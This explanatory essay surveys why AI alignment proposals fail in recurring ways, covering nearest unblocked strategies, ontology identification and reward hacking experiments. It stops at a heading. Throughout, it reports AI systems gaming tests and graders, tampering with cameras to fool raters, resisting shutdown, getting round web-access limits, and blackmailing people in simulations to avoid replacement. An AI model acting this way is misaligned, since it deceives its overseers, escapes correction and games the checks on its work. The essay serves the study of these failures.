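# Recurring failures across AI alignment proposals, and whether they show an obstruction in the problem itself

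## What it means for alignment proposals to keep failing in the same way

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. This is hard partly because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a large neural network until its outputs score well on some measure, and find out afterwards what it has learned to do. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a system can score well while doing something they would never have approved. An alignment proposal is a method for making a capable system do what its developers intend despite this problem. Some proposals change where the score comes from, for instance by asking people to rate the system's plans, or by giving those people AI assistants to point out what they missed. Others restrict which actions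 the system may take, or try to read its plans directly from the network.

Critics have objected to many alignment methods, often for the same reasons. Even methods that start from quite different ideas seem to fail in the same few ways. Some researchers conclude that an obstacle in the problem itself causes these failures, while others blame the methods or the critics.

How easily a proposal fails depends on the standard it has to meet. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, set a demanding standard in *Desiderata for AI alignment* (2017). He wanted methods to be secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method keeps working even under conditions chosen to make it fail. A competitive one is cheap enough, and performs well enough, that developers would use it instead of an unaligned one. Without that condition the problem is trivial, since anyone can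 avoid building a dangerous AI by building a system too simple to be dangerous. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning techniques grow more powerful. A hand-written reward that roughly matches what people want might work for a weak system but fail for a strong one that finds the places where the match is poor. Christiano granted that these requirements might be impossible to meet, but he wanted researchers to aim for them anyway and, if they failed, to find out exactly why.

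### Three ways of failing

A failure pattern is a way of failing, described generally enough to apply to more than one proposal. Three such patterns recur often.

If a system is forbidden from taking one harmful action, it may take the most similar action that the prohibition doesn't cover. This is called the *Nearest unblocked strategy*, after an article on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, set out much of his thinking. Similarly, when a legislature closes a tax loophole, accountants move their clients' money into an arrangement that falls just outside the new wording.

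A goal can also stop referring to the things it was about when the AI's picture of the world changes. Preventing this is the problem of ontology identification. The tutorial *Ontology identification* compares it to the problem of a person who learns that everything is made of atoms and can no longer see where love or free will fits in.

The last pattern comes from the evaluator gap, the difference between what the people or systems grading an AI can check and what is true. An AI that learns from grades may learn to say what its graders would believe, much as a student who knows the examiner is wrong about something can get full marks by repeating the mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) uses as its main example an AI that could tamper with the cameras through which people judge its work.

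These patterns overlap, so what look like two failures of a proposal may be one failure counted twice. For example, ARC describes its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification.

### The graveyard

In May 2026, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, published *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a post about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Wyeth observed that the various hopes for alignment look so different that a single obstacle common to all of them would be remarkable. But he also wrote that "such an expansive graveyard of failed proposals suggests a common culprit."

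Wyeth suspects that the obstruction is a matter of timing. An AI probably has to learn what a particular person wants by acting and watching what happens, because nobody can write it down in advance and no fixed set of examples covers it. But an agent competent enough to learn this way can already interfere with the people trying to correct it. Wyeth says that to prove his case he would still have to show that this difficulty affects every known path to a solution. He suspects that systems which only make predictions would interfere less, though they would also be much less useful. One reader replied that alignment has several core problems.

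Wyeth thinks alignment is probably possible, because people care a little about each other's preferences, so presumably a machine could care a lot. He offers a crude solution to a simplified version of the problem, which is to scan a person's brain and run the scan as a program with extra time to think. He doesn't count this as a practical answer because the technology is at least decades away. In the graveyard sentence, he infers only that the proposals share a stumbling block, which people could get past.

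The number of failed proposals also matters less than the number of different ideas behind them. ARC's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions to ARC's camera problem, groups the honourable mentions by strategy. If ten entries rest on one strategy and that strategy fails, researchers have learned about only one idea.

### Four explanations

Suppose, then, that many proposals really have failed in the same way. What could the culprit be?

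The repeated failures could come from an obstruction, which is a feature of the problem that causes every method meeting the stated requirements to fail. In that case, any new proposal that meets those requirements will fail too, and the sensible response would be to give up one of the requirements or stop building the kind of system that needs them. An obstruction may depend on a particular requirement, so one that rules out every competitive method may not rule out a slow and expensive one.

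Several proposals might instead share a design assumption that causes the same failure in each. Christiano explains the return of forbidden behaviour roughly this way. In a comment under Arbital's page, he called such difficulties a reductio of particular approaches, such as building an AI that pursues an explicit and directly defined goal. He thought nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then add penalties for the bad ways of doing it. Yudkowsky replied that the designs Christiano preferred, in which an AI takes the actions its overseers would approve of, would also turn out to maximise something once somebody spelled out their architecture. If developers can drop the assumption, the failures it causes are not evidence against designs that do without it. But if every sufficiently capable system has to be built on it, the assumption is itself an obstruction, and the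 two explanations are the same.

The repeated failures could also come partly from how proposals are judged. Most alignment proposals for very capable systems have been rejected by argument, because the systems did not exist yet, and a small number of people made many of the arguments. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, reviewed a variety of research proposals in one essay and criticised them all over the same difficulty, the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise and its alignment does not. He may well be right about all of them, but when one critic puts the same question to every proposal, the answers will be similar partly because of him. Deference makes this worse. Under the heading "Correlated failures", *The problem of graceful deference* recalls the technical reasons its author used to give in 2016 for working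 on decision theory. He now wishes he had simply said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it. People who choose their problems this way will tend to produce similar proposals and similar objections.

Finally, alignment could be a hard but soluble problem that nobody has solved yet. A comment on another Arbital page describes how theoretical research on hard problems often feels to the people doing it. Many approaches look promising, but each has at least one part, often exactly one, that doesn't quite work. Nobody can get past that gap until somebody understands it, and then the rest is often easy. If the commenter is right, we should expect repeated failures at the same point midway through a problem that people will eventually solve. The title of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) sums up this position fairly well. Its author recalls three reasons for worry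 that he set out at the beginning of 2024, including that long training on real-world tasks would select for misaligned agents. The highest chance he gave any of them of turning out catastrophic was 20 to 25 percent, which suggests that he saw serious difficulties but no insurmountable obstacle.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Researchers may make the same convenient assumption because the problem is hard, and a critic who keeps asking one question may have picked the right question.

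### How strong an obstruction?

People who speak of an obstruction can mean very different things by it. From weakest to strongest, the claim may be that:

1. simple fixes fail;
2. a whole class of methods fails, however its inventors fill in the details;
3. no method meets the worst-case standard, the requirement that no plausible story exists in which the method yields a badly misaligned AI;
4. no method meets even a modest standard, such as avoiding disaster while still getting most of the benefit.

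Each claim roughly implies the weaker ones, but none supports the stronger ones without further argument. Much confusion comes from people citing evidence for a weak claim as if it supported a strong one.

Yudkowsky calls a difficulty "patch-resistant" if it defeats simple fixes. A patch is a penalty, rule or training example that developers add to remove one observed bad behaviour. According to Arbital's *Patch resistance*, calling a difficulty patch-resistant means expecting most simple or naive solutions to regenerate it somewhere else instead of resolving it, but this "is not to assert that it is unsolvable". The page's main example is a shutdown button. The programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because the AI can achieve more of its goal while running. When they penalise the deletion, the AI writes a program that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise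 the restart, it builds a second system to carry on its work while it is technically off. Patches can also fail because what people value is complicated, and a horrible outcome can maximise a simple substitute for it, such as making people smile.

Still, every version of the shutdown story involves the same design, a system that maximises a score with penalties attached. The story is therefore good evidence about penalties, but not about other kinds of system. Arbital's own historical comparison shows that changing the underlying approach can solve a problem that repeated patches could not. Early AI researchers tried to express in formal logic that a ringing alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Each repair to the logic created new special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and probabilities together, later handled the same inferences compactly.

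Showing that a whole class of proposals fails requires an argument about what its members have in common. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, gives a worked example. He alternates between inventing a method and inventing a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Plain human feedback fails first, because the AI finds a plan that covertly takes over the cameras and shows the raters a pleasing fiction. He then considers a family of methods that give the raters AI assistants, and describes one story in which they all fail. In it, the AI learns a model of the world that also predicts events off camera, and the search that produced this model is too complex to split into pieces for the assistants. Developers must either discard the model and fall behind their competitors, or keep it and be unable to tell whether a plan ends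 in faked footage.

Christiano then moved to imitative generalization, a method outside the family that searches for models of the world that people can understand. His first story against that method turned out to be inconsistent, since it required a computer to simulate, in full physical detail, a world that contained the computer. A more complicated version survived, and he went back to repairing or replacing the method. So an apparent failure of a whole class of methods can turn out to be mistaken, and even a real one only gives researchers a reason to look outside that class. Showing that no method meets the worst-case standard would require an argument that also covers the methods nobody has thought of. Christiano treats finding such an argument as a separate goal, and says he would count reaching it as a kind of victory.

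Christiano put the chance of finding a method that passes the worst-case standard at only 25 to 50 percent, but he did not conclude that AI developers were probably doomed. In *My research methodology* he separates the worst-case problem, which he considers something like a problem in theoretical computer science, from the "real" one, which is messy and practical. The worst-case standard is deliberately severe, and a method can have a plausible failure story without ever failing. Christiano discarded human feedback because of a failure story that he thought pretty likely to come true eventually but "far from certain".

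*What is it to solve the alignment problem* offers a usable version of the modest standard, which is to avoid a bad takeover by AI and still get access to the benefits of superintelligent AI. Even this rules out some easy ways to be safe, such as never building the system or locking it in a box and never talking to it. A few writers do claim that nothing can succeed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the claim in its title, and Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction" and lists five impossibility results in support. One is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which puts it among problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general procedure. But a general procedure must work for every policy, while developers need only one capable policy that they can check, and they can design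 it to be easy to check. To conclude from Yao's result that no method works, one would also have to show that every policy simple enough to check is too weak to be worth having.

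## How a forbidden behaviour returns in a nearby form

Suppose a system picks whichever action scores highest on some criterion, and it picks X, which its developers don't like. They add a penalty to everything they recognise as X, and the system searches again. Whatever made X score well still applies, so the new top-scoring action is often X′, a similar action that the penalty doesn't cover (the "nearest unblocked strategy"). The developers penalise X′ too, and the system moves on to the next closest action.

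Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it works out that heroin makes people happy and starts planning to give them some. The programmers catch this in time and penalise it, so the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it looks into inventing an unlisted one. They define a category for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do the forcing, then to pay humans to do it. After they rule out all involuntary drugging, it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. They penalise that too, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit.

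The programmers in this story are lucky to see every plan before the AI carries it out, and to be able to change its goal whenever they like until the end. The quiet period after a patch still misleads them. A patched system can behave well simply because it hasn't yet thought of anything worse, and in that case its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once it has more options.

Arbital gives three preconditions for the pattern. The AI must choose actions by their consequences, or by some other search in which whatever favours the forbidden behaviour also favours similar ones. The domain must be rich enough that the developers can't be sure they have described all of these similar behaviours. And the developers must lack a complete definition of what they value, since otherwise they could give the AI that definition instead of a list of exceptions.

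Tic-tac-toe avoids this problem because it isn't a rich domain. If you forbid a program to play in the centre, you can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. Chess is far too large to check this way, but it has an exact definition of winning, so a good chess program drops a losing move without anyone having to ban it. A bad program might keep making the move. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an early program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If that is banned, the program may start moving the queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

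Outside games, most of the trouble comes from the missing definition. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary. "Make people happy, but not in a horrible way" sounds simple to someone who already knows what counts as horrible. Unless an AI fully shared that concept, it would also need a description of the boundary, and a few labelled examples probably wouldn't be enough to specify it.

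### How many patches?

A small calculation shows when the patches in the heroin story would end. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

Let N be the number of bad options that outscore the best good one, and suppose each patch removes a fraction q of the bad options still left. After k patches, N(1 − q)^k remain. That number falls below one after about

ln N / −ln(1 − q)

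patches, which gives these results:

| Fraction removed by each patch (q) | Patches needed if N is 1 million | Patches needed if N is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 |

The number of bad options an AI can think of matters much less than the fraction each patch removes. If the AI becomes capable enough to think of a thousand times as many bad options, patches that each remove half of the remaining options will need only about ten more rounds to eliminate them.

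Each round is also risky, because the developers write a patch only after the system has tried or planned something bad. If they have a 95 percent chance of catching each attempt in time, they have a 74 percent chance of getting through six rounds unharmed, a 36 percent chance of getting through 20, and practically no chance of getting through 1,375.

The calculation assumes that q stays constant, but it may change. The options left after ten patches are the ones those patches missed, so the eleventh may remove a smaller share of them. Developers may also get better at writing patches, which would have the opposite effect. Disagreement over whether patching will work is largely about q, that is, about whether a patch generalises to related behaviours or covers only the case that prompted it. Developers can also shrink N by raising the reward for the best good option, since N counts only the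 bad options that beat it.

### Broader penalties and the shutdown button

Researchers have proposed penalties that cover far more than a list of banned behaviours would. One idea is to penalise side effects in general, so that developers don't have to name each kind of damage.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world unreachable that it could otherwise have reached. Breaking a vase is penalised because no later action restores it. Choosing what to compare the world with is difficult. If it is compared with its starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from doing anything irreversible, such as eating their lunch. If it is compared with how it would have been had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt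 can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it smashes as it would have done anyway. Krakovna's group instead compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to put the vase back.

Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises an agent for changes in its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from collecting power. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, found that the agent can avoid the penalty by building a second agent to do the work. The penalty stays small whatever the second agent does, as long as the first agent's abilities remain roughly unchanged.

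The shutdown button has a similar history, even without the crude patches described earlier. In 2015 Soares and three co-authors considered an agent with one goal while the button is unpressed and another, shutting down, once it is pressed. If shutting down scores lower than carrying on, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it scores higher, the agent has a reason to press the button itself or frighten people into pressing it. They considered adding a correction that makes the expected score the same either way. This removes both incentives, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working, and the agent may build helpers that ignore the button. They left the problem open.

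In each case the penalty measures a specific quantity, and the troublesome option causes harm without changing it. These cases make the pattern look more general than the heroin story does, but they still involve penalties on a score. Whether the pattern occurs only in designs that search against a grader is a separate dispute. Most of the failures came from thought experiments and tiny simulated worlds, and at least one repair worked as its designers intended.

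### Learning what a patch means

Armstrong suggested that the AI learn what its patches are for. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When its owners tell it not to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. The robot could instead treat the patches as examples and look for what they have in common. Even the rule about white vases takes some learning of this kind, because the robot has to apply it in every room and every light. Armstrong hoped that with enough varied patches an AI might infer restrictions that look nothing like the ones on its list, such as not imprisoning small children. He also saw that it might learn to manipulate the people issuing the patches.

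What a robot learns depends largely on which rule is easiest to learn. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists vase colours, so a learner that prefers simple rules should learn the intended one. But if the owner rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than "do what the owner wants", and it fits the same evidence.

Arbital's article instead favours replacing the list of forbidden things with a list of permitted ones, or whitelist. Any new option the AI thinks of is then forbidden by default, so the danger no longer grows as the AI thinks of more options. But a whitelist also excludes every good option that nobody thought to approve, and a developer with less cautious competitors may not want to accept that loss. Permitted steps can also add up to something nobody would have permitted.

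### What happened after real fixes

An early case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built to invent and improve its own rules of thumb. He used it to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders, and Eurisko proposed using warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules allowed such swaps, but players had made them only in desperation. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that swapping took time. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet down. This is a single case reported by the program's creator, but it matches Arbital's account well.

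The modern evidence mostly concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up conditions close to those in which a forbidden behaviour returns in a nearby form. They wrote 72 simulated sets of rules, including 32 based on real regulations whose loopholes had later been closed by amendments. They removed those amendments and trained a language model to score as highly as possible under the remaining rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, the set-up added a plain-language patch to the rules for the next round, and any strategy that violated a patch earned nothing.

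The trained model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61 percent of the real amendments. A version that saw its own growing list of patches but did no learning rediscovered those behind 43 percent. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total number of discoveries. On rules modelled on US drug-patent law, the model's early discoveries followed the order of the real reforms. It first exploited a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that bills still before Congress would close.

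For five of the regulations, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds. The model found 65 distinct loopholes in the airline-ticket rules, which received 54 patches, and 64 in the drug-patent rules, which received 58. It found only 12 in the National Basketball Association's salary cap, which received 12 patches. If each patch to the airline-ticket rules had removed half of the remaining bad options, then by the formula above there would have had to be about 18 quadrillion at the start for any to last through 54 patches. These patches must therefore have been narrow, unless every rewording counts as a new option. Liu and colleagues reached the same view by reading the strategies. Many patches blocked the way an exploit showed up in the score but left its mechanism intact, so the model kept the mechanism and adapted its wording to the patch.

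Still, the patches had some effect. In four of the five cases, scores peaked early and then declined, so later loopholes gained less. These results come from a simulation run by language models, and Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that no defence can work.

Thaman (2026) reports a much more encouraging result in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models long tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them out. When Thaman removed the folder containing the file, the same model solved the task honestly. Across all the models, a package of such measures cut exploits by 88 percent, from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while success on the tasks fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The best single measure, a stricter boundary around the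 grading, removed about 42 percent of the exploits.

That looks like a very high q, but Thaman tested finished models, whereas Liu and colleagues' model kept learning after each patch. A finished model may do the work when it finds a shortcut closed, but a model still in training has many more chances to find a remaining shortcut and be rewarded for it. Thaman expects diminishing returns from this kind of hardening unless the tests improve along with the models.

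Thaman also made his tasks harder to solve honestly, with longer solutions, more data and tighter limits, but kept the shortcuts the same. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0 to 1.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3. The Claude figure is too small to mean much alone.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed the same kind of return during training. They gave two small language models programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models began by rewriting the tests, but they put in checks that their own code then failed. This earned little reward, so they turned to solving the problems properly. After about 25 training steps they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with lines that printed a message and checked nothing. Nobody had blocked the original trick, so the behaviour returned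 without having been forbidden. On easier problems, one of the two models stayed honest. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning, the cheating returned sooner. In terms of the calculation, the good option had become worth less and N had grown.

These problems also arise in ordinary training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, 12 percent of all attempts in a coding environment, and 43 percent of the attempts that earned a reward, exploited copies of the reference solution. The copies were in build folders, package archives and software caches, so a rule against looking in any one of those places would have left the rest available. The team removed the leaks it had identified. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had been discarding training examples in which its model Composer issued a broken command. Composer learned to issue broken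 commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so Cursor began counting those examples as failures. Cursor also describes a subtler version, in which Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

### Fixes meant to generalise

If narrow patches are the problem, developers could target what the exploits have in common. To try this, Wu and Tang collected pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone was taking an illegitimate shortcut, and found the direction in the model's internal activity that separated the two. None of the sentences concerned programming, yet when a hacking attempt was compared with another attempt, the hack scored higher along this direction about 97 percent of the time. They then reduced the reward for high-scoring attempts, which suppressed hacking more reliably than steering the model's activity while it wrote.

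A penalty like this could cover exploits that nobody has listed. It could also teach a model to hack without showing the activity that the penalty detects, which would move the original problem from the exploits to the signal used to detect them. Wu and Tang anticipated part of this problem and gave no bonus for unusually low shortcut scores so that the model would have less to gain from suppressing them.

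*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to look for nearby forms of a forbidden behaviour in advance. The method trains one model, the Hacker, to earn a high score while a second, the Auditor, estimates whether each answer is genuine. The Hacker loses reward for answers that the Auditor rates as suspicious, so it has to search for exploits that the Auditor misses. Developers can then find some of these exploits before the system they plan to release learns them.

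Teaching a model good values in general should have the highest q. The results so far are mixed. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave an open-weight OpenAI model several stages of character training, then rewarded it for exploiting flawed coding tasks. They tested it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating or special-casing. The character training did not prevent the hacking.

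In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on synthetic documents to give it a belief that should have stopped reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. Their tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but learning to hack still made it misbehave more widely. Closing the loopholes in the training tasks did help. So did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker. A broad lesson can therefore generalise, but teaching a model the right belief doesn't guarantee that it will.

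Blackmail is the most encouraging case. In simulated offices in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes threatened people to avoid being replaced. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of the scenarios. It also reports that after Anthropic changed its training, its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards showed no blackmail in tests. Anthropic's alignment research blog describes later simulations in which AI agents committed other misconduct, including altering records and making a hidden code change. This would count as blackmail returning in a nearby form only if the models did these things because blackmail had been ruled out, and the simulations don't show that.

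### Breaking a rule and getting round it

Blackmail also differs from most of the cases above because a model that threatens an executive to save itself isn't exploiting a gap in a rule's wording. Some of the models in those simulations disobeyed explicit instructions. A system that understands a rule and breaks it needs different motives or outside enforcement, and better wording would do little to help. A system that obeys the rule but finds a permitted equivalent of the forbidden behaviour needs a broader rule or a better understanding of the rule's purpose.

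Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations test only the second kind of failure, because strategies that broke a patch earned nothing. Thaman's tasks are harder to classify. His instructions never mentioned cheating, though a person would probably have known that the grader's answer file was off limits. Where the models' reasoning was visible, 72 percent of the exploits came with an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was more efficient.

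Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during testing and internal use. The cases seem to be of two kinds. In some, Claude got round a technical limit by a route that the limit didn't cover. In others, it went past restrictions that a person would have recognised as a reason to stop. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) that the company didn't say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred, so the report can't show how common either kind is.

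According to Rijo, Anthropic says that its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report. Any decent patch blocks the cases that prompted it, so this is weak evidence about q. Anthropic seems to want more evidence, since it has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools catch such behaviour reliably.

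## How a goal loses its object when the AI's picture of the world changes

Developers would need fewer patches if they could give an AI an exact goal that took only a sentence or two to define. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, picked such a goal to see what problems would remain. The task is to write a program that, when run on an absurdly large computer, makes as much diamond as physically possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The program scores a whole history of the universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend in this arrangement.

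Nobody knew how to write the program, and neither vague values nor a lack of computing power could explain why. Yudkowsky also considered an easier version, in which the computer sits outside the universe it acts on and so doesn't have to model itself. He thought the main remaining difficulty was ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world contains, such as atoms, people or quantum fields.

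### Looking for diamonds inside a predictor

The standard design for an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody could build. AIXI considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into its observations and rewards. It favours short programs, drops those that predict wrongly, and takes the action that the remaining programs predict will lead to the most reward.

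Suppose we want AIXI to maximise diamond instead of reward. We would have to read the number of diamonds off the programs it predicts with, and according to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, there is no general rule for doing that. We know what a program's outputs mean, because they are predictions of what AIXI's webcam will show next, but the program could compute them in any way. It might contain a model of every atom in the room, in a format that nobody recognises. Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a universe until an advanced civilisation evolves there, then uses that civilisation to predict what the webcam will show. To count the real diamonds, we would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even that would work only if it had been keeping track of diamonds.

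Asking for pictures of diamonds doesn't help either. AIXI could get those by building a machine that takes over the webcam.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital then tries restricting the agent to hypotheses we can read. This agent considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them in 1900. Each atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is attached to. To count diamond, the agent only has to count the 6s attached to four other 6s.

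The problem arises when the agent runs in the real universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A person who wanted diamonds would learn this and conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons. The agent can't do that, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. It still has to explain the results of quantum experiments, and the simplest explanation available to it is a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. So it tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It's hard to predict what it would do, but it no longer has a reason to make diamonds in the real universe.

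Arbital describes this agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, and the mathematics supports this description. The agent ranks its actions by adding up P(w) × U(w) over all possible worlds w, where P(w) is the world's probability and U(w) is its score. A world made of quarks has no effect on the ranking if its probability is zero or if its score is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that can't believe in quarks therefore behaves exactly like one that believes in them but is indifferent to everything made of them.

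Nobody would make this mistake now that we know about quantum mechanics, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. According to Arbital, the problem is also likely to arise well before any new physics. A realistic AI would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

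### Rebinding the goal

To keep making diamonds, the agent needs a way to restate its old goal in terms of its new model. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem, and says nobody had even a candidate formula for it.

The old goal may not settle every case in the new model. Once an agent knows about neutrons, it can see that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more than usual. They form the same bonds but are heavier, and the old goal may not settle whether they count as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but he could include that only because he already knew about neutrons. The choice hardly matters for diamonds, but a similar choice about who counts as a person matters a great deal. Arbital gives the example of chimpanzees. If an AI replaced its concept of a person with a list of brain regions and mental abilities, the list would implicitly determine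 whether chimpanzees were people, even if the AI's developers had never considered the question.

Having the AI ask its programmers when it isn't sure runs into the same problem, because the AI needs to know what a programmer is. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't identify either programmers or diamonds in that model.

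In the comments under the article, someone who appears to be Paul Christiano disagreed. He argued that whatever process first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics, though more likely its idea of a programmer would adjust along with its idea of physics. He thought the whole problem was an artefact of the example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the AI's model. He said everyone already agreed that this approach was a dead end for real goals, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently reacted to the problem in the same way. He did think it was a real problem to get agents to care about things in the world, but he found this a very strange way to describe it. If he is right, the diamond example is evidence against hand-written goals, and the problem is much less serious for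 methods that learn their goals.

### The difficulty in other methods

The problem was first noticed in hand-written goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered agents whose goals refer to states or objects in their current model. When such an agent replaces its model, its goal may be undefined, and it can't plan until it has resolved the crisis. The philosopher Rao Pärnpuu adapts one of de Blanc's examples to show that a small change can cause this. An agent that can move only left and right has the goal of reaching the right-hand end of its world. In a square grid, it can do this from any row. But if somebody adds a square to the end of the top row and puts the agent in the row below, the agent can't reach the right-hand end of the world, and the goal doesn't specify whether the end of its own row counts.

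In value learning, an AI uses people's behaviour or examples to work out what they want, so nobody has to define the goal by hand. But what the AI learns still consists of patterns in its own model, and those patterns can stop holding. Stuart Armstrong has argued that an AI that behaves well in training and badly in a wider environment is going through an ontological crisis, because the patterns it relied on no longer hold. On this view, the problem is very common and hard to tell apart from ordinary failures to generalise, which affect nearly everything that learns from data.

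Other methods try to keep the AI's model readable. Arbital suggests confining an AI to a language of causes and categories, in which "diamond" might be category 803,844. A program could find the category from a description, such as things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and search again whenever the model changed. But a language rich enough to describe any universe can also describe a computer running some unreadable program. If that were the simplest explanation of the AI's observations, the diamonds would be hidden again. Imitative generalisation also searches for models that people can understand, and runs a related risk that an unreadable model will predict better.

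### One problem or several?

So the same name comes up in discussions of several quite different methods. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that it is an umbrella term for problems of very different difficulty. He distinguishes five kinds of change in a model:

| Kind of change | Example | What might preserve the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A law linking the old term to the new one |
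| Multiple realisability | Different brain states all count as pain | More observation, and sometimes a theory of why they belong together |
| Incommensurability | "Mass" changes its meaning between Newton and Einstein | Understanding both theories, since no direct translation exists |
| Environmental context | An AI that promotes a city's economic growth learns how big the universe is | Simulating whether the wider view helps or hurts the original goal |
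| Social context | A society changes its mind about who counts as a person | Watching how people speak and behave |

The last remedy is risky, because an AI that had learned the word "person" from a slave-owning society would have learned it wrongly. Pärnpuu also discusses goals that never had an object. Medieval engineers might have built a machine to prevent disease by killing witches. If the machine discovered that witches don't cause disease, it shouldn't find the nearest equivalent of a witch and carry on, so a rule that always preserved the old goal would be a bad one.

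The diamond examples support Pärnpuu's case for splitting the problem up. With AIXI, we can't find the diamonds even if the model never changes. With the classical-atom agent, we can find them at first but lose them when its model of physics changes. Even if we could find every nucleus and translate every term, we would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts. These are problems of finding a concept, carrying it over to a new model, and deciding what it covers. A method could solve one and fail at another. So when critics report that two proposals both fail at ontology identification, the failures may be different, which would make them weaker evidence of a common obstruction than two cases of the same failure.

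Pärnpuu suspects that somebody will eventually unify these problems, partly because the human brain already copes with all of them in a wide range of circumstances. That is also a reason to doubt that the problem is insoluble, though people have a mixed record. Physicists who learn quantum mechanics still want diamond rings, but the idea of a person has changed enormously over a few centuries.

Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that the problem had not yet come up in practice, because programmers could still adjust their systems by hand. Arbital lists it among the problems that developers are more likely to avoid, at least for an AI whose workings they know. Developers might be able to read changes to the AI's model as fast as it makes them, or most changes might leave some levels of the model unchanged.

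### Concepts that any mind would find

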